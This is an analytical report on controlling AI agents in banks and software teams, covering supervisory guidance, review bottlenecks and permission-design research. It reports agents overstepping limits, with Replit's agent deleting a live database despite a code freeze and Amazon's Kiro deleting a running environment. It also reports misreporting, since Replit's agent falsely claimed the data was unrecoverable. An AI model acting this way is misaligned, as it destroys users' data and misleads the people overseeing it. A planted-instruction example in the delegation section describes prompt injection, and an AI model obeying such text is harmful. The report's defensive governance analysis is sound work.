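An invented case shows what each approach is good for. Suppose a bank runs ten copies of a payment agent in ten teams, each with its own manager. On Monday the bank moves them all to a newer model. The old model checked every doubtful address with the mapping service, but the new one skips that step if the address ends in a valid country code. "CA" is the code for Canada and also the abbreviation for California, so the agents start marking payments to Californian suppliers for Canada. Together they make this mistake 600 times a day, and by Friday evening 3,000 payments are wrong.

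A clerk could also mistakenly place Los Angeles in Canada, but she would process only about 80 payments a day, at five or six minutes each, and a colleague at the next desk would know the right country. A single copy of the agent takes 30 seconds per payment, so it could repeat the error 2,880 times a day if it worked around the clock.

The job description limits the damage. If it lets the agents change only country codes, the amounts and account numbers stay intact, and most of the money is delayed or returned instead of lost. An access review finds nothing, because every copy has the access it should have. The performance scorecard may even improve, since skipping the mapping service saves time. The reviewers could catch the error on Monday morning, but "CA" looks right next to "Canada", and they have a long queue of corrections that have nearly always been right.

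Ten managers who each oversee one copy of the agent do worse than one manager overseeing all ten would. Each copy makes 60 bad payments a day, but its manager hears about perhaps three and puts them down to bad luck. If one manager becomes suspicious and suspends or coaches her copy, the other nine keep making the same mistake.

If the bank treats the agent as software, it looks for one defect rather than ten poor performers. Version records show that the model changed on Monday, and an engineer can restore the old one for all ten copies together. A search of the logs finds all 3,000 affected payments. Better still, the bank could have tested the new model on last month's payments, where it already knew the right countries, before using it on new ones. It could also have updated one copy first, which would have meant 60 errors by Monday evening instead of 600. An automatic cut-off could have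 halted the agents when the share of payments marked for Canada jumped.

So the software approach is much better at finding, stopping and repairing the error. The staff approach still contributes narrowly defined jobs and people whose duty is to look for errors. The example lacks one person who owns the design that all ten copies share and can halt them all. That person, or whoever approved Monday's change without testing it, should answer for the 3,000 payments before any of the ten managers does. BNY's sixteen steps suggest that it does not rely on management by scorecard alone. It would lose little by keeping the badges, as long as somebody also owns each design.

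### How supervisors assign responsibility

British law puts the responsibility on senior individuals. Under the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a bank needs the regulators' approval for each person in its most senior posts and must set out in writing what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can penalise the person by showing that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank properly oversaw the supplier involved in a failed computer migration in 2018.

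An agent cannot hold one of these posts, even if it has an employee number. After the Californian payments, a British regulator would focus on the executive responsible for payments or technology rather than the ten managers. Blaming the agent or the provider of its model would not help that executive much, but evidence of proper testing might.

American supervisors have mostly addressed the bank as an institution. For fifteen years their main text on this subject was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk is the danger of losses from decisions based on a model's output, such as a wrong credit score. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve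 and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

In a footnote to the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from its scope, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the right controls for anything the guidance omits. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

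The footnote probably matters less than the complaint suggests. The agencies define a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", which describes a credit score but hardly an agent that works out where York is. They also could not enforce the guidance directly, because supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. A bank is free to apply the principles to its agents, and several of those principles would have helped with the Californian payments. The agencies describe it as sound practice to assess the risk of many models together, including their reliance on common data or assumptions, and to have independent experts with enough standing to force a change.

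In April, the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. By October, the three agencies were privately asking banks what limits they set on agents, whether they could audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The report added that regulators were not yet telling banks what to do.

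The OCC went further on 4 November with its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for bank examiners aimed at generative and agentic AI. The title is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong and how much the system does by itself, not on how advanced it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

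The OCC suggests that a bank's board and senior management identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). This is closer to the single owner missing from the ten-team example than to a separate manager for each copy. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a bank generally remains accountable when it hands the work to a supplier. The same law firm lists controls the OCC mentions for agents, including rate limits, automatic cut-offs and tested fallback procedures. The OCC also warns that approving actions in high volume can undermine human oversight. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* highlights the OCC's point that a system can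 do harm while running normally in a technical sense. This is what happened with the Californian payments.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that activity outside an agent's approved purpose "may be treated as a control failure" even if the result looks reasonable. The word "may" makes this permissive rather than strict. The framework creates no enforceable standards and is written almost entirely in terms of what a bank could consider.

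The OCC's framework may not cover most of BNY's digital employees. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), it applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. BNY's main bank has long held a New York state charter, and the Federal Reserve and the state's regulator supervise it, although the group also owns a smaller national bank. For the main bank, the relevant federal guidance is still the April text, which excludes agents in a footnote.

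The OCC's tiers are still useful for judging what BNY has built. The lowest, Tier 4, is for tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. BNY's payment agent handles client money, but a person reviews each correction, which puts it somewhere in between. If the bank dropped that review, the agent would move to Tier 1, even though its login, manager and job title would stay the same.

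## Software teams whose agents change live systems

BNY's coding agent writes a patch and then waits for a manager to approve it. Other software teams let agents run commands in production, the live system that customers use. A bad command there can erase a company's records, whereas in the development copy, where programmers test changes, it might waste an afternoon. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. That December, Amazon's cloud business had an outage that press reports traced to another agent.

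### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, had worked with the agent for nine days on an app for a database of business contacts. He had built the whole app and kept its database on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post relaying a press account of the case.

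Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning that nobody may change it. He had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reports. The agent deleted the production database anyway, then told him he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state. LatestLY reproduces his 18 July post correcting the agent's claim.

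The agent was supposed to be doing development work, but it had access to live data because Replit did not yet automatically separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin had ordered a freeze and demanded to see changes first, but he gave these instructions only in a chat, and no software enforced them.

Dhaka Stream reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The data was recovered, but accounts differ on how. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed to backups and a one-click restore. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that says it covers database changes, so the agent was wrong about a feature of its own platform. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still restore. A team that uses agents should write down its recovery steps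 beforehand instead of asking the agent for them.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Within days Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode to let customers discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases is the most valuable of these measures because it protects live data even if the agent ignores instructions.

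Some coverage focused on the agent's own account of the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and scored the event 95 out of 100 on a data catastrophe scale. This account is poor evidence of what went wrong, as are other explanations that models give of themselves.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Replit as both developer and deployer of the agent, and Lemkin among those harmed. Lemkin would ordinarily count as the deployer because he put the agent to work. The listing still seems fair, since Replit supplied the agent, the database and the backups, and only Replit could separate the databases for every customer.

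### Amazon's Kiro and the December outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro was involved in a mid-December outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro change a system, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the software ran. The outage lasted 13 hours.

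The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agent had operator-level permissions and that nobody had to review its changes. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal, in which it said that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. The region was in mainland China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It called the interruption brief but did not explain how its engineers restored the service. It said it had since added numerous safeguards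 but named only one, mandatory peer review for production access.

The Financial Times also reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages. Amazon called the claim that a second one affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

### Misconfigured access or agent failure?

Amazon attributes the December outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not to AI. Somebody had incorrectly set up a role, which is a bundle of permissions. Amazon argues the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with an engineer typing commands by hand.

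That is true, but it explains only why the deletion was possible, not the decision to delete a running system. An engineer with the same role could have done it too, but most would hesitate before deleting something customers were using. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose deletion as the best available fix. Permissions designed for engineers are tolerable because engineers use them cautiously, and that safeguard is lost when an agent is given the same permissions.

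Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. If Kiro worked as described, either an engineer approved the deletion, so prior approval failed as a check, or somebody had set the agent to act without asking, so there was no such check. Amazon did not tell CRN which of these happened.

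So misconfigured access is better seen as part of an agent failure than as an alternative to it. Amazon's diagnosis is a sound guide to repairs, because engineers can correct an access role in minutes but cannot make a model reliably cautious. Replit's most important repair was also to access. The diagnosis is more self-serving as a way of assigning blame. Amazon both made and used the tool, so it is responsible for this outage either way, but if a Kiro customer had the same outage, calling it "user error" would blame the customer.

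*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a smaller case with the same combination. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates it was supposed to delete. It erased the live database, which held years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He blamed himself for letting the agent both make and execute the changes, which had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

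An agent can still contribute to a failure when a person carries out the change. After outages on its shopping site in early 2026, Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", according to Fortune (2026). Amazon again called this a user error, and added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The Financial Times reported an internal email about making senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies requiring this (Rogelberg, *Proceed with caution*, 2026).

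### Can reviewers keep up?

Peer review, the safeguard that Amazon named, works only if colleagues have time to read the changes. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect and then merge into the shared code. Agents can write pull requests much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what happens next. It uses a mid-sized software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a "2×" target, to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use.

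Developers started using the tools at different times, so the researchers could compare them. They measured how much each developer's monthly output changed after they first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If everybody submitted 10% more pull requests because management was counting them, the subtraction would remove that 10%. The method assumes that, without AI, the adopters' output would have changed by the same amount as their colleagues'. Output was flat before adoption, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

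Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase that includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The researchers' main estimate for AI itself is a 1.46-fold increase, which combines a jump of about 12% when a developer first adopts AI with a gain that grows with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14% to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they are more confident that there is a gain than they are about its size.

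Review changed more clearly.

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. On these figures, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review before the mandate. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the mandate, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The number of pull requests that people reviewed had more than doubled, but the number without human review had grown ninefold. Much of the extra reviewing was also cursory, since the typical reviewer's approvals without comment doubled while reviews with comments stayed at about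 three a month.

Overall waiting times at the company fell because more changes skipped substantive human review, and late in the period the company began approving some of these changes automatically. Nine in ten pull requests that did receive such a review were finished within around 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 hours before volumes rose.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose an estimated 1.4-fold per developer but fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, because the number of pull requests rose faster.

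A team reverts only the faults it has noticed, so these figures can miss outages, slow deterioration and code that nobody understands. They also seem to conflict with an analysis, cited by Nolan, of 470 pull requests from open-source projects. CodeRabbit, a code review firm, found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written pull requests as in the human ones. Both findings can be true if tests and reviewers catch most of the extra faults before they do harm, or if nobody has found them yet.

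This company offered unusually good conditions for AI, with generous budgets and many new projects, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds a milder version of the same problem. People reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for much of it.

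### More code, but fewer extra releases

Much of the additional code never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The number of commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180% with the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents. The number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%.

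The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because these agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits increase by 140%, which is still far above 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to people at the later stages, who must still review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple case shows how restrictive this is. If code (C) and human effort (H) count equally at some stage, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

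output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With code (C) and human effort (H) both at 1, output at that stage is 1. If C then grows without limit while H stays at 1, the first term vanishes and output approaches 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, a gain of only 26%.

The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. The term "human bottleneck" also gives managers a reason to be impatient with reviewers, because it sounds like something to remove. The delay includes checking as well as waste. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after an outage.

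### What it would take to check everything

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 reviewers. Few companies that bought agents to save labour would hire that many people, so most would check a sample.

Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 10 harmful actions a day. If reviewers check a random 5%, they look at 500 actions, which takes two people about a day. Even if they recognise every harmful action they see, they catch on average 0.5 of the 10. On about 60% of days (0.95 to the power of 10), the sample contains no harmful actions, and the reviewers report that everything is fine.

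Random samples are still useful for measuring the error rate. Over 20 working days the reviewers would see 10,000 actions and find about ten harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the error rate roughly and to notice if it triples. But sampling at this rate prevents very little harm, especially if the review happens after the agent has acted.

### Checking the dangerous actions first

The same 500 checks achieve more if the company first sorts actions by how much damage they could do and how hard they would be to undo. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 actions, such as deleting live data or changing who has access to it, score badly on both counts. A person checks all 400 before the agent takes them, and the other 100 checks go to a random sample of the remaining 9,600.

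If six of the ten harmful actions are among the 400, perfect reviewers catch all six, plus an occasional one from the sample. If only two are, they catch about two, four times as many as under random sampling. If harmful actions are no more common among the 400 than elsewhere, the reviewers catch 0.5 a day, the same as under random sampling. Even then they do more good, because most of the errors they catch would have been hard to repair.

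Replit's deletion and the reported one by Kiro would both have been among the 400. A practitioner interviewed by Elsayed and Jones applied a similar rule to factory equipment, insisting that a human validate any change to its settings before an agent makes it.

Sorting actions by risk fails when an action ends up in the wrong group. Grigorev's automation had confused a test copy of a database, which is harmless to delete, with the production version, where deletion is disastrous. If the agent labels its own actions, the mistake that leads it to delete live data can also lead it to label the deletion as safe. The label should come from outside the agent, for instance from a rule that any deletion in the live database needs approval.

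Small errors also add up. The 3,000 Californian payments in the BNY example were each easy to correct, so none would have gone to the front of the queue. An error stays easy to undo only if somebody notices it in time, so the random sample is still worth having. Some harmful actions can't be undone even though they change nothing in the company's systems, such as sending customer records to an outsider.

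Real reviewers also make mistakes. David Loker, CodeRabbit's vice president of AI, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have crashed the company's production database. Two minutes may not be enough to find such a fault. The same doubt applies to human review of medical denials in WISeR, a US Medicare programme. At two minutes each, checking 400 serious actions a day takes more than 13 hours, and reviewers with a long queue may start approving without comment, as those at the company with the "2×" target did.

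A company can also shorten the queue by making some of the 400 actions impossible. Once Replit's agent cannot access the live database during development, nobody needs to check whether the agent is about to delete it. Formal permission schemes extend this approach to other kinds of action.

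## Technical designs for limiting what an agent may do

Replit protected its customers' live data by blocking the agent's access to it during development. Most limits are harder to define. The furniture maker, for example, wants its invoice agent to pay suppliers, but not too much, too often or to the wrong people. During 2026 researchers published several designs for limits of this kind. Nearly all are definitions, proofs or prototypes, and there is hardly any evidence of how they perform in a working business.

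### Why accounts, roles and tokens fit badly

Business software mostly controls access with accounts, roles and tokens. An account identifies a person. A role gives everyone in a job the same permissions, so a new payables clerk can open whatever the other payables clerks can. A token lets one program act for a person in another program without learning that person's password. OAuth is the common standard for these tokens. When someone connects a calendar app to their email, they approve a list of uses, and the app receives a token for those uses.

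Elsayed and Jones found that agents in large companies usually use an employee's account, with all its access. The logs then show the employee's name whether the employee or the agent made a payment.

A token limits an agent's access, but Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth was built for more predictable software. A token's contents are fixed once it is issued, but an agent chooses its actions as it works and may need one that nobody listed. Agents also pass work to each other, which requires nested tokens, as when a coding agent hands a task to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf. A busy administrator will be tempted to issue one broad token instead, which violates the principle of least privilege.

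Narrow permissions can be dangerous in combination. An agent that is allowed to read the customer database and send email can email the database to an outsider. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses this case to show that access control can forbid a kind of action but not a sequence of actions. Removing one of the permissions doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may need both for its ordinary work.

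Several agents can together expose private information even when each reads only data it has permission to read. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes one agent that reads a first dataset, another that reads a second and a third that merges the results for a user. Suppose the first dataset holds the dates when named staff were on leave, and the second holds medical claims with dates but no names. The merged table may reveal who was ill. Tallam, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, stresses that this can happen without an attacker.

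Kaptein and colleagues accept that written instructions make a forbidden action less likely, but nothing enforces these instructions, as with Lemkin's code freeze. The designs below therefore check an agent's actions with ordinary software outside the model.

### An identity for each agent

Ibrahim and Li want agents to have identities distinct from those of users and ordinary programs, and to act only on authority a user has delegated to them. BNY's digital employees meet the first condition because they have their own logins. The second condition is stricter because every permission an agent has must trace back to a person who holds it.

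Kaptein and colleagues add a register that lists each agent's purpose, risk class, owner and tools. An agent with missing entries cannot start. The register also stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the agent's definition. The system recalculates the hash at the start of each task and blocks the agent if it no longer matches the stored one.

Such a check might have caught Monday's change in the Californian payments example if the agent's definition included the model version. It would miss a change that a provider made to the model without changing its name. To catch that, the bank would also have to test the agent's behaviour.

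### Delegation that can only shrink

In Ibrahim and Li's design, delegation works like a contract whose terms the system checks each time the agent acts. They distinguish six kinds of terms, which the furniture maker could use as follows.

| Kind of delegation | What it allows | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | All of the finance director's access |
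| Scoped | Some of the delegator's actions or data | Pay invoices, but not add suppliers |
| Conditional | Action in stated circumstances | Pay only from the company's own network |
| Temporal | Action within a stated period | Pay until the end of the month |
| Depth-bounded | A limited number of onward delegations | Pass work to a sub-agent, which may not pass it on |
| Group | Action once several people have agreed | Pay after two directors approve |

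Full delegation amounts to the borrowed login under another name. The other kinds can be combined.

When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, it may pass on less authority than it has but never more. Engineers call this attenuation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies it to time as well, and defines a permission as four items:

k = (ρ, ω, γ, τ)

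Here ρ is the resource, ω the operation, γ the set of conditions and τ the time the permission expires. The invoice agent's permission might be (supplier account, pay, known supplier and at most £5,000, Friday 6 p.m.). A sub-agent's permission may expire before the invoice agent's but not after it. If the sub-agent's permission expires on Thursday, an intruder who takes over the sub-agent loses the permission then too.

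Ibrahim and Li store these relationships as a network of links between people, agents and files. An agent may open a file only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation the file belongs to, and a chain of valid delegations connects the agent to a person who may open the file.

In their example, a developer named Alice delegates work to a planning agent, which gives one sub-agent access to design documents and another access to the code. Someone has planted an instruction in a design document to push the code to the live system. The sub-agent that reads the document may try to follow it, but the system refuses because that sub-agent has no access to the code. The attack can still succeed if the planner relies on a misleading summary of the document and asks the coding agent, which does have access, to make the change.

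Ibrahim and Li proved that, under their assumptions, adding agents leaves people's existing permissions unchanged, and that every successful request by an agent traces back to an authorised person. They built the design on OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, and ran it on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even with nearly 800,000 stored relationships. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were slow. No agents did real work in these tests. The design assumes that a single trusted authority runs the checks and that every action passes through them.

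### Taking permission back

If Alice withdraws her delegation, the planner and its sub-agents fail the next check, unless someone else has also authorised them. Withdrawal is harder with tokens, because a service that accepts a token without checking elsewhere can still accept it after its owner has cancelled it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal, describes two options. The service can look up each token and every earlier token in the chain, which slows each transaction. Or tokens can last only about five minutes, so that an agent whose token has been cancelled fails when it tries to renew it.

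*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) expresses the possible damage from a cancelled agent as the agent's speed multiplied by its token's lifetime. At 100 actions a second, the agent could take 30,000 more actions before a five-minute token expires. The paper instead proposes a token that expires after a fixed number of actions. If that number is 50, the agent can take at most 50 more, however fast it works.

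In 120 simulated runs, this approach cut unauthorised actions 120-fold in one scenario and 184-fold in another. The improvement depends on the speeds and limits that the researchers chose, so the simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic. They advise against giving tokens limited only by time to agents that take more than about ten actions a second. But the value of each action matters too. An invoice agent that makes one payment every 30 seconds is far slower than that, yet it could make ten payments of £4,900 each in five minutes.

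Cancelling a token may also leave work running. If the finance director cancels the invoice agent's token at noon, for example, a payment already scheduled at the bank for 5 p.m. will still go out unless someone cancels it there. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), the token may already have created another token, started a job that continues without it, or authorised the first stage of a transaction whose second stage does not check the token. The paper proposes a protocol that lists everything that grew out of the original permission and treats each item as open or unknown until there is evidence that it has closed.

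### Matching permissions to the stakes

Putting every action through the strictest of these checks would be far too expensive for an agent that sorts invoices into folders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal published in February, makes permissions stricter when more is at stake.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving an agent standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to undo. For critical tasks that involve sensitive information, the agent gets access only when it needs it and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The furniture maker's agent, for example, could always assign invoices to accounts, but it would get access to the bank only for a particular payment. Shavit and colleagues had already tied human approval to reversibility. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same idea to access,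 so the agent has no bank access to misuse between payments.

Limiting each credential to a single task reduces the confused deputy problem, a computer security term for cases where an outsider tricks an agent that has valid credentials into using them for the outsider's purposes. An ordinary access check allows the action because the credential is genuine. If the credential works only for one payment to one supplier, a deceived agent can do much less with it.

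Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that permissions specify operations as well as data, so that an agent could, for example, read certain rows of a table but not change them. They would require separate permission to delegate, because an agent that is good at a task may not be good at judging which other agents to trust. If it cannot judge this, an outside checker would have to approve the delegation.

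The weakest part of the scheme is its use of reputation. Agents with good records would earn standing permissions, and a sudden fall in an agent's score would cancel its tokens all the way down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a good score by accepting only easy tasks. A score earned fairly can also mislead. The ten payment agents in the BNY example would have had excellent records on Sunday night, but they would have earned them with the model that the bank replaced on Monday. A sensible rule would reset an agent's score whenever its model changes.

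Tomašev and colleagues offer an untested framework. Whoever adopts it has to do the hard work of sorting tasks by stakes, with the same risk of mislabelling as in Grigorev's case.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A payment that is harmless alone may be the tenth of its kind that morning. Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, propose rules that take such history into account. They call the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task its path, and define a rule as a function:

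π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, with its entry in the register. P is its path so far, and s\* is its proposed next action. Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, which holds facts that no single path contains. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

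Ordinary access control is a special case. It gives 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, and depends on nothing else. The furniture maker's limit of £5,000 per invoice depends on the amount, but not on what the agent has already paid.

Suppose a supplier's faulty billing system sends the same £4,900 invoice ten times under ten different numbers, and the agent wrongly matches each one to the same delivery. Every payment is below £5,000, so all ten pass and £49,000 leaves the account. The finance director then adds a second rule, which gives 1 if the new payment would take the day's total above £10,000 and 0 otherwise.

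| Payment | Amount | Within £5,000 per invoice? | Day's total if paid | Within £10,000 per day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,900 | Yes | £4,900 | Yes |
| 2 | £4,900 | Yes | £9,800 | Yes |
| 3 | £4,900 | Yes | £14,700 | No |

The system stops the third payment, so £9,800 has gone out instead of £49,000. The rule limits the loss and gives somebody a reason to look, although it can't detect duplicate invoices. It will also stop the third payment when three genuine invoices of £4,900 arrive on the same day, so the payment should go to a person for a decision instead of failing. Kaptein and colleagues allow for this with a system that can let an action pass, pause it for advice or approval, or block it and end the task.

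Where the system finds the running total depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If the agent handles all ten invoices as one task, its own path contains the earlier payments. If each invoice is a separate task, each path starts empty and the total has to come from the shared record Σ. If several copies of the agent are working at once, the shared record can be out of date. Suppose the company has paid £4,900 and two copies check the total at the same moment. Each works out that its own £4,900 payment would bring the total to £9,800, so both go ahead and the true total is £14,700. The system can prevent this by reserving the money when it approves a payment.

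Delegation can also let agents exceed a spending limit. Suppose an agent may pay £10,000 a day and passes its authority to three sub-agents. Attenuation only requires that each sub-agent's limit be no higher than its parent's, so each could receive a limit of £10,000 and together they could pay £30,000 a day. To keep total spending within the original limit, the sub-agents' limits must add up to no more than £10,000, or all three must draw on one shared total.

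Most of the rules that Kaptein and colleagues expect organisations to use give only 0 or 1. Some are graduated, such as one that rates an outgoing message as riskier the more sensitive the data the agent has already read. The system combines the results into a single score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If any rule gives a score of 1, the combined score is 1. But ten rules that each give 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action even though no single score is high. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so two rules triggered by the same fact count it twice. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules in a mode that records violations without blocking anything.

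Their paper contains no experiments, but it describes one implementation by Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work. Kyvvu's software checks actions before they happen. Its scores indicate how serious a concern is, but they are not yet probabilities because nobody has enough records of real violations to calibrate them. The software's shared record can also lag when many agents run at once, which is the weakness in the example of the two copies. Kaptein and colleagues also want all agents to stop if the checking system fails, at least where regulation requires the checks. That is the safe choice, but the company then needs people who can pay invoices that day.

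There is some evidence from elsewhere that such checks work. Tallam cites tests in which a system called PCAS raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93% across leading models. PCAS tracks how each of an agent's actions depends on earlier ones and enforces rules outside the model. Tallam also cites an evaluation using deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which Claude Code's permission system missed 81% of the cases it should have caught. These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to compare the two approaches.

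### Duties as well as permissions

Workplace rules often cover both whether someone may take an action and what they must do afterwards. A clerk may make a large payment, for example, but must then report it. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (June 2026), Joshi, Finin and colleagues write such rules for agents. "Deontic" refers to the logic of what one may and must do.

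The AgenticRei system has four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which waive obligations. Further rules determine which one applies when they conflict. The system refuses any action that no rule permits, and it also refuses if an error occurs during the check.

In their main example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment by itself. It may do so with an approval from the treasury, which must carry a credential from the issuer that the policy names. The payment then creates a duty to file a report with the American authorities within 15 days, unless the recipient belongs to an exempt class. (By law these reports concern cash, so an agent paying invoices by bank transfer would rarely owe one.)

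AgenticRei's most useful feature is that the policy includes the threshold for a high-value payment. Joshi and colleagues want to prevent what they call authority creep, the gradual drift in an agent's powers that Alvarez & Marsal also warn about. Raising the furniture maker's limit from £5,000 to £8,000 would mean changing the policy, and the log would show which version applied to each payment. Somebody could still approve the change carelessly, but there would at least be a decision to examine.

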